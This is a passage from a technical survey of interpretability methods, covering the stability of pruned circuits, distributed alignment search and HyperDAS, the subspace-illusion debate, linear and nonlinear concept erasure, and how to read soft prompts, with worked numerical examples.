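Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. Across seeds, the circuits had nearly the same size and KL divergence, but their edges differed. For most pairs of runs, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two circuits was between 0.5 and 0.7. For circuits of equal size, this means that two runs share between two-thirds and about four-fifths of their edges. Two random circuits that each keep 1 percent of the edges would have a much lower overlap, about 0.005. Still, a fifth to a third of each circuit's edges differed between runs, with little change in KL divergence.

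Changing the method can make a larger difference. Haider and colleagues list the attention heads that node pruning and Edge Pruning kept for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Edge Pruning kept 41 heads, with at least one in each of the 12 layers. Node pruning kept 21, with none in layers 2 to 9, where Edge Pruning kept 18. The circuits aren't equally faithful (their KL divergences were 0.36 and 0.60), but their task scores were almost identical. A researcher who saw only one circuit could reach a very different conclusion about whether attention in the middle layers matters than a researcher who saw only the other.

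The Gemma results look more stable. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* trained ten masks with different sparsity penalties and found that the features in the smaller circuits nearly always appeared in the larger ones. The circuits therefore don't change completely when the penalty does, but the experiment didn't test whether a different random start would lead to another family of nested circuits. A reader of the paper commented that sparsity penalties tend to pick one feature from a group of strongly interacting features. If training picked the same feature each time, the circuits would look stable even if the model used the whole group.

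Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether the edges in a circuit matter to the full model, by removing each edge from the circuit and from the model. Edges that were important to the model were also important to the circuit, in almost direct proportion. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. The check covers only edges that the search selected, so it can't detect parts of the mechanism that the circuit misses.

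Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant, which would explain why the circuits found with different seeds overlap only partly. The search could also be responsible. If many edges finish half open and have little effect on the score, as in the hard concrete masks that Li and Janson trained, small differences between runs could decide which ones pass the threshold. The overlap figures fit both explanations. Either way, an edge that appears in all 12 circuits is more likely to be part of the actual mechanism than one that appears in half of them.

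## What goes wrong when the place where a concept is stored is chosen softly?

An edge mask chooses among parts that the model's design already separates, but a concept such as the country a city belongs to may have no part of its own. It can be spread over thousands of neurons, so researchers look for a subspace of the activations that stores it. They also have to make two discrete choices: how large the subspace is and at which words to look for it. In one experiment with soft choices of words, three models had nearly equal scores before rounding, but two failed afterward.

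### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. Given a hypothesis about an intermediate result that a model computes, DAS searches for a subspace that stores this result. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extension of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to answer "Yes" if a price lies between two bounds and "No" otherwise. One hypothesis was that Alpaca first computes whether the price is above the lower bound.

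Suppose the base input has bounds of $2.50 and $7.50 and a price of $1.50, while the source input has bounds of $3.50 and $8.50 and a price of $9.50. The correct answer to both is "No". The source price is above its lower bound. If we copy that one fact from the source run into the base run, the hypothesis predicts "Yes", because the base price is already below its upper bound.

DAS tries to make this swap inside the model. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs, and P is the projection onto the subspace, the base run continues from

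h_b + P(h_s − h_b).

This is an interchange intervention on a subspace, since it copies only one part of the source state. Gradient descent rotates the subspace to make the predicted answer more likely, without changing the model's weights. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

A subspace can rotate smoothly, so the search over its orientation needs no relaxation. The number of dimensions and the token positions do need it because they are discrete choices. Token positions are part of the search because every token has its own activation vector at each layer. For a vector with 1,024 entries, trying every number of dimensions would take 1,024 separate searches.

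### A soft number of dimensions

The extension, Boundless DAS, learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. It lists the rotated dimensions in a fixed order and gives the subspace two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Dimension k then has the mask value

m_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The intervention takes a share m_k of that dimension from the source and the rest from the base. During training, the temperature β falls from 50 to 0.1. At the start, the mask needs about 220 dimensions to fall from 0.9 to 0.1 at the edge of a wide subspace. At the end it needs less than half a dimension, so rounding can noticeably change only about one dimension at each edge, out of Alpaca's 4,096.

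This design is much safer than thousands of independent edge masks, any of which can end training partly open. Wu and colleagues round the mask for evaluation, and the lower-bound hypothesis then reached 90 percent accuracy, above the model's own 85 percent on the task. Two rival hypotheses reached only 70 and 72 percent. In the successful runs, the subspace shrank to between 5 and 10 percent of the dimensions while accuracy stayed stable. The paper doesn't compare scores before and after rounding, so the evidence that the gap is small is the mask's design and the high accuracy after rounding.

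The learned width is harder to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) trained Boundless DAS with a penalty on width to find where models distinguish two frequency bands in their data. It reports perfect accuracy with about 29 dimensions in the smallest model and about 12 in the largest, and interprets the decrease as compression. The accuracy shows that these dimensions are enough, but the exact width also depends on the penalty's strength and how far training got in 500 steps.

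A width means even less when accuracy is low, because a soft boundary always settles somewhere, even if the search has found almost nothing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a model for the carry passed from one column to the next in arithmetic. The learned subspaces took up about half of 4,096 dimensions, yet the swaps worked on only one of 64 test pairs in one version (1.6 percent) and eight of 64 in the other (12.5 percent).

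### Soft token positions in HyperDAS

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the choice of token positions. It trained a second network, a hypernetwork, that receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the internal states of Llama3-8B on two prompts. The hypernetwork selects the subspace and pairs tokens between the prompts. If the base prompt is "Vienna is in" and the counterfactual prompt is "I love Paris", copying the country from "Paris" into the last token of "Vienna" should make the model continue the base prompt with "France".

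The pairing is a matrix G with one row for each base token and one column for each counterfactual token, plus an extra column for "leave this token alone". A softmax makes the weights for each base token add up to 1. The replacement state for base token b is then

h̃_b = G(b, self)·h_b + Σ_c G(b, c)·ĥ_c,

where ĥ_c is the state of counterfactual token c. HyperDAS copies the chosen subspace of h̃_b into token b. If one weight in the row is 1, this is an ordinary interchange intervention. Otherwise the model receives a mixture of several tokens' states.

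At test time, a double argmax makes the matrix discrete. An entry becomes 1 if it is the largest in both its row and its column, and 0 otherwise. Base tokens without a partner keep their original states. To prepare for this, Sun and colleagues add a sparsity penalty to the loss, with a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1.5 over the second half of training. The penalty sums each counterfactual token's weights across all base tokens, replaces any sum of 1 or less with 0, and averages the results over the counterfactual tokens.

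Sun and colleagues compared models trained with no penalty, a moderate one and an excessive one on prompts about occupations. All three scored about 94 percent with blended interventions, so the score gave no indication of which model would work after rounding. Without the penalty, the model copied the last token of the counterfactual subject into most of the base tokens, which did not work with one-to-one pairing. With too much penalty, it mixed all the hidden states together and failed completely after rounding. Only the moderate penalty produced a usable pairing.

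### Why a stronger penalty made things worse

One would expect a sparsity penalty to push the matrix toward 0s and 1s. The formula suggests why it didn't. Take two prompts of eight tokens each and consider three possible pairings:

| Pairing | Highest column total | Penalty before weighting | Effect of the double argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual token copied into six base tokens | 6 | 0.75 | Removes at least five of the six copies |
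| One token paired with one token | 1 | 0 | None |
| Every weight equal to 1/9 | 0.89 | 0 | Raises whichever entries are slightly larger to 1 and removes the others |

The penalty rules out the first pairing but does not affect the other two. It only limits how often the method can reuse a token, and a mixture of all the tokens uses each one less than once in total.

The mixture is even the less likely of the two to be penalized, because a softmax never gives weights of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the correct pair has a weight of 0.98 and the seven other base tokens each put 0.01 on the same counterfactual token. The column total is 1.05, and the penalty applies to the whole total, not just the 0.05 above 1. Training can avoid the penalty by making the pairing sharper or by lowering every weight in the column, including the correct one. If the penalty is strong and the blended score is just as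 good either way, the loss does not favor the sharper pairing.

Rounding then changes the intervention drastically. An entry of 0.11 that is the largest in its row and column becomes 1, a ninefold increase, while the other entries in that row and column become 0. Penalizing the entropy of each row would at least distinguish the mixture from a one-to-one pairing, because the entropy is zero only when a single weight is 1.

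### The version that worked

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether swapping the subspace for one attribute changes that attribute and leaves the others alone. Averaged over both requirements and five kinds of entity, HyperDAS scored 84.7 percent after its soft choice of positions was rounded to a discrete one. The previous best method, which always intervenes on the last token of the entity's name, scored 76.0 percent. Choosing positions softly can therefore lead to a better discrete choice than a fixed rule.

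Even the working version may lose a lot when rounded. Its rounded benchmark score for occupations was about 75 percent, compared with 94 percent for the blended interventions. Sun and colleagues don't say whether both figures come from the same trained model, so the 19-point difference is only weak evidence of a loss from rounding.

They take the failures as a sign that blending gives the search too much freedom. By combining many hidden states, the hypernetwork can build a state that no prompt would produce, which they consider closer to steering or editing the model than to describing it. The equal scores support this interpretation, since a blend can produce the right answer without identifying a place where the model stores the attribute.

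However, passing the rounding test doesn't prove that a location is real. In an early version, the hypernetwork had access to the part of the base prompt that showed which attribute it asked about. The hypernetwork learned to do nothing when that attribute differed from the one it was supposed to change, which gave the right answer without separating the two attributes. Doing nothing is already a discrete choice, so rounding would not have exposed this shortcut. Sun and colleagues removed the shortcut by hiding that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork.

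The benchmark result is also ambiguous. For three-token city names, the best version usually copied information from the last token of the counterfactual name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base name. Sun and colleagues note that if a concept has one location, reading it and changing it should happen at the same place. When they trained the hypernetwork to treat the two prompts alike, the score fell to 76.9 percent, barely above the older method. Most of the improvement came from letting the two positions differ, so the improvement is weaker evidence about where the model stores the concept.

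### The subspace illusion

A learned subspace can also mislead when every choice is discrete. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that swapping a single direction can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their direction is either swapped in full or not at all, so there is no rounding gap to measure.

A network that copies a number x to its output illustrates the problem. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

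With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The dormant second unit becomes active because the disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been swapped, although that unit still has its old value of 1.

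Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small when they used DAS to look for where the model stores the order of the two names in the indirect-object task. In one multi-layer perceptron, swapping activations along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, although replacing the layer's entire activation slightly increased that preference. Most of this layer's activation space is disconnected, because the next matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to only 768. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction and swapped along what remained, the preference fell by only 13.5 percent.

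Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed Boundless DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same test to the third unit of the small network, which both sides regard as a legitimate location. Part of this direction is also disconnected, because some combinations of the second and third units cancel in the output. They calculated that removing this part would give an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the legitimate direction.

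That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1, but the formula for swapping a direction requires length 1. With the correct length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The disputed direction also passes, because in a network with a single output, the remaining vector always points along (0, 2, 1). So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles. The evidence from GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain, doesn't have this problem.

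Wu and colleagues also object that the learned direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may be overfitted and should be tested on other facts. They also reject the word "illusion" and would regard a confirmed case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

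### How much of the effect comes from the training objective?

DAS relaxes the score even when it doesn't relax the subspace. Accuracy has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training uses a smooth measure instead. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes its loss as a differentiable relaxation of the exact-match test. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the loss keeps falling as a direction's effect grows, even after the answer has changed.

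Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured the consequences by comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. The whole-state swap involves no training, so its effect comes from the model alone. In six small language models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the swap at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At one word of a movie review, for example, swapping the whole state moved the answer 9 percent as far as replacing the entire input did, while the learned direction moved it 86 percent as far.

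Swapping one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state because, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the total. If the whole state moves the answer by 1 and one direction moves it by 1.2, everything else must move it back by 0.2. Training for a larger effect favors directions that leave out this opposing part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole-state swap, most of the excess disappeared. This shows that the size of a learned effect depends largely on the training objective. A direction with the right effect size could still use the wrong pathway.

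The comparison therefore doesn't decide the dispute. In the three-unit network, the disputed direction and the whole state both move the output from 1 to 5, so the direction's effect is no larger than the whole state's. In GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory does have a larger effect than the whole layer, but so does one that they accept. That direction, in the residual stream, reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole state. They accept it because it agrees with what earlier researchers had found about the circuit, and because its effect was still 127.5 percent without the disconnected part.

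Some later researchers have avoided the incentive. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) selects subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible and uses swaps only to test them afterward. It runs these tests in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

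## Can a concept be partly erased?

Concept erasure also works with subspaces, but it deletes one instead of swapping its contents between two inputs, as DAS does. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the search for the right subspace as a game. One player chooses a projection P that removes k of the D directions in a representation. The other chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor, to recover the concept y from what remains:

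min_θ max_P Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here xₙ is the representation of example n, and ℓ is a convex loss such as cross-entropy. In this formula, the projection can respond to the predictor. In practice the order is the reverse, because anyone who receives the erased representation can train a new predictor on it. The number that matters is therefore

h(P) = min_θ Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

the loss of the best linear predictor trained after the erasure. The erasure works if this loss is as high as that of a constant guess.

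### An exact solution for regression

When the predictor is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution that removes only one direction. For centered data, that direction is Xᵀy, which is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the concept y. After it is removed, no combination of the remaining features covaries with y, so the regression can do no better than predict the average.

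Suppose a representation has two features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and the concept y is x₁. Their covariances with y are 1 and 0.8, so the solution is to remove the direction (1, 0.8). The remaining component is proportional to x₂ − 0.8x₁, which is uncorrelated with y.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains the best predictor, removes the direction of its weights, and repeats. In the example, the best predictor puts all its weight on x₁, so INLP first removes (1, 0). That leaves x₂, which still explains 64 percent of the variance in y. A second round removes x₂ too, leaving nothing of the representation. INLP eventually erases the concept, but it can remove more directions than necessary.

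### Relaxing the projection

For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula and used a relaxation called R-LACE. The projections that remove k directions don't form a convex set, because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. In two dimensions, for example, one projection may keep only the first feature and another only the second. Their average halves both features, and applying it twice quarters them, whereas applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once. R-LACE allows all such averages, which together with the projections make up the Fantope.

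A true projection here has k eigenvalues of 0 and D − k eigenvalues of 1, so the eigenvalues of each matrix in the Fantope must sum to D − k. The published formula gives the sum as k, which is correct for I − P, the matrix that describes the removed part.

Training alternates between a gradient step on θ to lower the loss and one on P to raise it. The second step can take P outside the Fantope, so the algorithm then moves P to the nearest point inside. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every eigenvalue and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1, with the amount chosen so that the clipped values have the required sum. With D = 3 and k = 1, for example, eigenvalues of 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3 become 1, 0.8 and 0.2. If training ended there, rounding would turn them into 1, 1 and 0.

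### Why shrinking a direction doesn't erase it

Before rounding, a matrix with eigenvalues of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 has erased nothing. All its eigenvalues are positive, so it has an inverse. If the weights θ predict the concept from x, then the weights P⁻¹θ predict it equally well from Px, because

(P⁻¹θ)ᵀPx = θᵀx.

If the matrix P scales a direction down to 0.01, a predictor can still use that direction as well as before by making its weight 100 times larger. A neural network can undo the scaling in its first layer, so the same is true of nonlinear predictors. If the unrounded matrix in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* is invertible, any advantage it has over the nearest projection must come from limits on the predictor.

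A linear map can erase part of a concept, but only by deleting some directions completely, as INLP does in its early rounds. In the relaxation, a matrix's eigenvalues add up to D − k and none exceeds 1, so at most k of them can be 0. If exactly k are 0, the others must all equal 1, and the matrix is a true projection. A fractional matrix therefore deletes fewer than k directions, and some true projection deletes all of those and more. No fractional matrix does better on h(P) than the best projection, so the relaxation has no gap by that measure.

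Gradient descent can't optimize h directly, because h has the same value for every invertible matrix and can rise only when an eigenvalue reaches exactly 0. Changing an eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0 barely changes the matrix, but it can reduce a perfect predictor to guessing. The concept is therefore erased when the eigenvalues are rounded, not gradually during training. R-LACE gets a useful gradient during training only because it measures the loss of the current predictor, which hasn't yet adapted to the latest change in P.

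The same lag can make shrinking look like success. When P scales a direction by 0.01, a gradient step of the usual size changes the predictor's effective weight on that direction by only a ten-thousandth as much as before. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Suppose the concept is a single feature with variance 1, P scales it by s, and the predictor minimizes the squared error plus 0.0001 times its squared weight:

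| Scale s | Effective weight sθ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the predictions are still perfectly correlated with the concept, and rescaling them would recover it exactly. The concept seems almost gone because the error is close to 1, which is the error a constant guess would have.

Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, against a classifier that predicted gender. By the end of training, that classifier was right less than 55 percent of the time, but a newly trained one predicted gender with more than 99 percent accuracy. The fine-tuning changed the whole network, so shrinking may not explain the result, but the experiment shows why erasure needs to be tested with a newly trained predictor rather than the one used in training.

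### Is the relaxed game convex-concave?

Ravfogel and colleagues state that the relaxation makes the game convex-concave, which would allow algorithms that provably find its equilibrium. A convex-concave game requires a loss that is convex in θ, which one player chooses to minimize it, and concave in P, which the other chooses to maximize it. Cross-entropy meets the first condition but not the second, because it is a convex function of θᵀPx, which is linear in P, and is therefore convex in P.

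A single example with label 1 shows that cross-entropy is not always concave in p, the share of the relevant feature that P keeps. If the predictor's score is 2p, the cross-entropy is 0.693 at p = 0, 0.313 at p = 0.5 and 0.127 at p = 1. If it were concave, its value at p = 0.5 would be at least 0.410, the average of the values at the two ends.

Letting the predictor adapt fully doesn't make the problem concave either, although the paper's appendix describes it that way. Suppose only the first of two features reveals the concept. Deleting that feature raises h to the loss from guessing, while deleting the other leaves h unchanged. The matrix halfway between these two projections halves both features, and h is no higher than with no erasure.

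Because the loss is convex in P, a blended matrix's loss for a fixed predictor is at most the average loss of the projections it blends. Some true projection is therefore always among the worst cases for that predictor, so the game as written has no relaxation gap. This may also be why R-LACE ended near a true projection in the one run whose eigenvalues the paper plots. In that run, with k = 6, it almost fully removed six directions and kept the rest almost intact.

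The projection that most increases one predictor's error can leave information that a new predictor can use. In the regression example, suppose the original predictor outputs x₁. The worst projection for it removes roughly the direction (1, 0.39) and raises its squared error to 1.34, compared with 1 for a constant guess. A predictor trained afterward can still explain 32 percent of the variance in y. The correct projection, which removes the direction (1, 0.8), raises the original predictor's error less but leaves nothing that a new predictor can use.

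Alternating updates can keep adjusting the matrix P to the latest predictor, and Ravfogel and colleagues report that the objective did not converge smoothly. In the experiments on word vectors, they froze P after every 1,000 batches, trained a predictor to convergence, and returned the P with the highest loss. If they ran these checks before rounding, the recorded losses depended on how thoroughly they trained each predictor. The tests of the rounded projection with new classifiers are better evidence than those losses.

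### A Fantope relaxation that is provably tight

*StablePCA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fantope for a problem that really is convex-concave. Given several datasets, the goal is to keep k directions that explain as much variance as possible in the dataset where they explain the least, so the matrix's eigenvalues add up to k here. The adversary chooses a mixture of the datasets. The explained variance is linear in the matrix and in the mixture weights separately, so an algorithm can provably approach the relaxed optimum.

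The hardest mixture is the one whose k largest eigenvalues have the smallest sum. Wang and colleagues prove that if its kth eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next one, the relaxed problem has a single optimum, which is a true projection. If the two are equal, the relaxation can fail. For example, suppose three datasets lie in a plane, each with variance 1 along its own line, and the lines are 60 degrees apart. An equal mixture of the three has the same variance in every direction, so its two eigenvalues are equal. The matrix that multiplies everything by 0.5 explains a variance of 0.5 in each dataset, but no single direction explains more than 0.25 in all three.

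The method also measures how much rounding reduces the worst-case explained variance. Because the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the relaxed optimum, this reduction limits how far the rounded projection can fall short of the best one. The reduction stayed below 0.003 in all the simulations. These guarantees don't apply to R-LACE, because its loss function isn't linear in P.

### Removing gender from word vectors and biographies

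Ravfogel and colleagues first tested R-LACE on GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors. Before erasure, a linear classifier could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones perfectly. After R-LACE removed one direction, the classifier's accuracy fell to almost 50 percent, no better than chance. INLP had not reached chance after removing 20 directions. But this is an easy test for linear erasure, because the labels came from each word's position along the line from "she" to "he".

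The second test used short biographies, which BERT turned into vectors, with labels for gender and profession. These are the results for the version of BERT without fine-tuning:

| Erasure | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% |
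| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52 percent of the time. R-LACE reduces gender prediction to that level by removing one direction and barely lowers profession accuracy, while INLP has to remove about 100 directions and lowers profession accuracy by seven points. So the relaxation found good projections in practice, even though the argument for its convergence is wrong.

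A later result shows that removing one direction is enough to linearly erase any concept with two values. R-LACE's results therefore don't establish that gender occupies only one direction, and INLP's results had earlier suggested that it occupies many.

### LEACE erases without a relaxation

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average representation. Deleting c − 1 directions is always enough to achieve this for c classes, so for two classes it is enough to delete one, the difference between their averages. The one-dimensional result for gender therefore follows from using linear predictors and two-valued labels, and we can't infer from it how the model stores gender.

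In matrix form, the map x → Px + b erases the concept if and only if

PΣ_xz = 0,

where Σ_xz holds the covariances between the features and the class labels. An invertible P can't satisfy this unless those covariances were already zero. The condition is also linear in P, so the average of two matrices that satisfy it satisfies it too. The set of erasing matrices is convex from the start, and there is nothing to relax or round. What made the original problem discrete was the requirement to use an orthogonal projection with a fixed number of deleted directions.

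Among all the maps that erase the concept, LEACE selects the one that changes the representation least on average. For a single concept variable with covariances s, feature covariance Σ and feature average μ, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − s · (sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s).

In the example with two features, LEACE gives (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁). It deletes x₁, the concept itself, and subtracts from x₂ the part that x₁ predicts. The average squared change is 1.64, compared with 1.78 for the orthogonal projection and 2 for INLP's two rounds. LEACE is still a projection, but an oblique one, so it doesn't generally move a point to the nearest point of the remaining subspace.

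On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to chance with a small change to the vectors. R-LACE came close but took about 100 times as long. There is therefore little reason to use the relaxation when the predictor is linear and the set of labels is known.

Unnecessary deletion matters even more when researchers use erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured the damage to its word predictions. They compared two erasure methods, INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions, and LEACE, which deleted 17. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. A researcher who used only INLP would probably have misidentified the layer where BERT relies most on part of speech, because deleting hundreds of dimensions damages much more than one concept.

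### Erased overall but readable within groups

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. They also show that a concept can be linearly erased from a whole dataset and still be readable within parts of it. In one of their cases, hospitals share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes are strongly associated.

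Call the diagnosis W and the chest tube Z. Suppose Z is linearly erased within each diagnosis, so that the average vector is m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for those without, whatever the value of Z. If π_z is the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those with Z = z, the average vector for that group is

m₀ + π_z(m₁ − m₀).

Erasing Z from the whole dataset requires these averages to be equal for Z = 0 and Z = 1. Because the association makes π₀ and π₁ different, the averages can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear predictor can use the vectors to make the diagnosis. An eraser that preserves some linear signal for the diagnosis can therefore satisfy only one of the two requirements.

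He and colleagues found the predicted leak in practice. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The leak also appeared in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. Their variant of LEACE instead removes the differences within each diagnosis, which restores most of the lost accuracy for linear predictors. The chest tube can still be predicted to the extent that it correlates with the diagnosis.

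This may help explain a fairness result in the LEACE paper. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of men and of women in the same profession. Erasing gender from the classifier's input vectors reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised it to 0.158.

### What nonlinear predictors can recover

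Linear erasure makes the class averages equal, but the classes can still differ in spread or shape. After R-LACE reduced linear classifiers to chance on the word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with more than 90 percent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend passing the erased vectors only to linear classifiers.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap with kernels, which implicitly add nonlinear features to a representation. They applied the R-LACE game to the enlarged set of features, then trained a network to produce ordinary vectors with the same information removed. This usually worked against a classifier with the same kernel. With a polynomial kernel, for example, average accuracy at predicting gender fell to 59 percent. But a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings predicted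 gender with 98 percent accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 percent whichever kernel they had used to erase it.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains this failure. Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against predictors that are linear in that space. The paper's method instead trains an encoder to minimize HSIC, a measure of dependence between the representation and the concept. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two are statistically independent. In tests on BERT, the best earlier method left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT was fine-tuned. The new method brought the classifiers close to chance.

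A low value of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, is weaker evidence that a concept has been erased than an exact zero. With a smooth kernel of fixed width, multiplying a representation by 0.01 divides its HSIC by roughly 10,000 without removing any information. Evidence for methods that minimize HSIC therefore comes from classifiers trained afterward to predict the concept, and their failure shows only that those particular classifiers couldn't predict it.

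Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also penalize HSIC, but train a second network to reconstruct the original vector from the erased one and the concept label. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the concept, the erasure removes the concept and keeps everything else. Training isn't guaranteed to meet either condition. On the BERT biographies, with gender accuracy at about 56 percent, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent, compared with 61 percent for the better version of Akbari and colleagues' method.

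Their proof also assumes that the concept is independent of the information worth keeping, which isn't true of gender and profession. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, equally large group are nurses. A prediction that is independent of group membership must label the same share of both groups as nurses, so it is wrong for at least 40 percent of people overall. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy less on representations from some newer models, and they suggest that the loss may come from the model rather than the world. Some of the loss can come from the model, but no model can avoid the part caused by a real association between the concept and the information worth keeping.

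Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor while preserving the rest of the information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, so that an erasure method could not find it but someone with the key could still read it.

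## Can a soft prompt be read as text?

The words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors are a poor guide to what the prompt does. Comparing the vectors with words seemed natural because each one enters the model where a word's embedding normally goes, and for this reason soft prompts once looked easier to interpret than masks or subspaces. Newer methods have a language model describe the prompt instead. These descriptions often identify the task but not how the prompt gets the model to perform it.

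### Nearest words

Lester and colleagues, who call their method prompt tuning, trained prompts of 100 vectors on eight language-understanding tasks. With the largest T5 model, these prompts matched the results of retraining all 11 billion weights.

To interpret the learned prompts, Lester and colleagues listed the five tokens closest to each vector. These tokens were usually similar in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", whereas the tokens closest to random vectors were not. About a fifth of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ dataset concern nature or science, and many of the tokens closest to the BoolQ prompt's vectors were words like "science" and "technology". They suggest that a prompt may prepare the model for a subject. But the words made little sense as a sequence, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same nearest token.

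The nearest words also depend on where training began. When Lester and colleagues started some vectors at the names of the answer categories, those names were often still among the nearest tokens after training. The names also appeared when training started elsewhere, so the prompts had learned something about them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts of one to three vectors to help a vision-language model find objects in specialized images, such as aerial photographs. Every vector started at the embedding of a space character, and its nearest text tokens stayed close to that start. In one test where the question didn't name the object, the nearest text tokens still revealed little, but the nearest image patches showed the object.

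### How far away is the nearest word?

Nearest-token projection, the usual rounding rule for prompts, replaces each vector with the closest token embedding. The result depends on the measure of closeness. Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0), token B has (3, 3), and the soft vector is (1, 0.1). The nearest token is A by distance or angle, but B by dot product. The dot product favors long embeddings, so it would match even A's own embedding to B.

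A bigger problem is that most points in the space aren't close to any token. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a soft prompt that makes Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, answer concisely. Its nearest tokens were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that have nothing to do with brevity. All had a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the prompt, so they were nearly at right angles to it.

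Chance alone would produce a similarity of that size. Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 2,560 numbers. The cosine between a random vector and any one token's embedding would typically be about 1/√2560, or 0.02, in size. The largest of 262,000 such independent values would be around 4.6 times as big, or 0.09. This estimate is rough because real embeddings aren't random directions, but it gives no reason to think "London" was a meaningful match.

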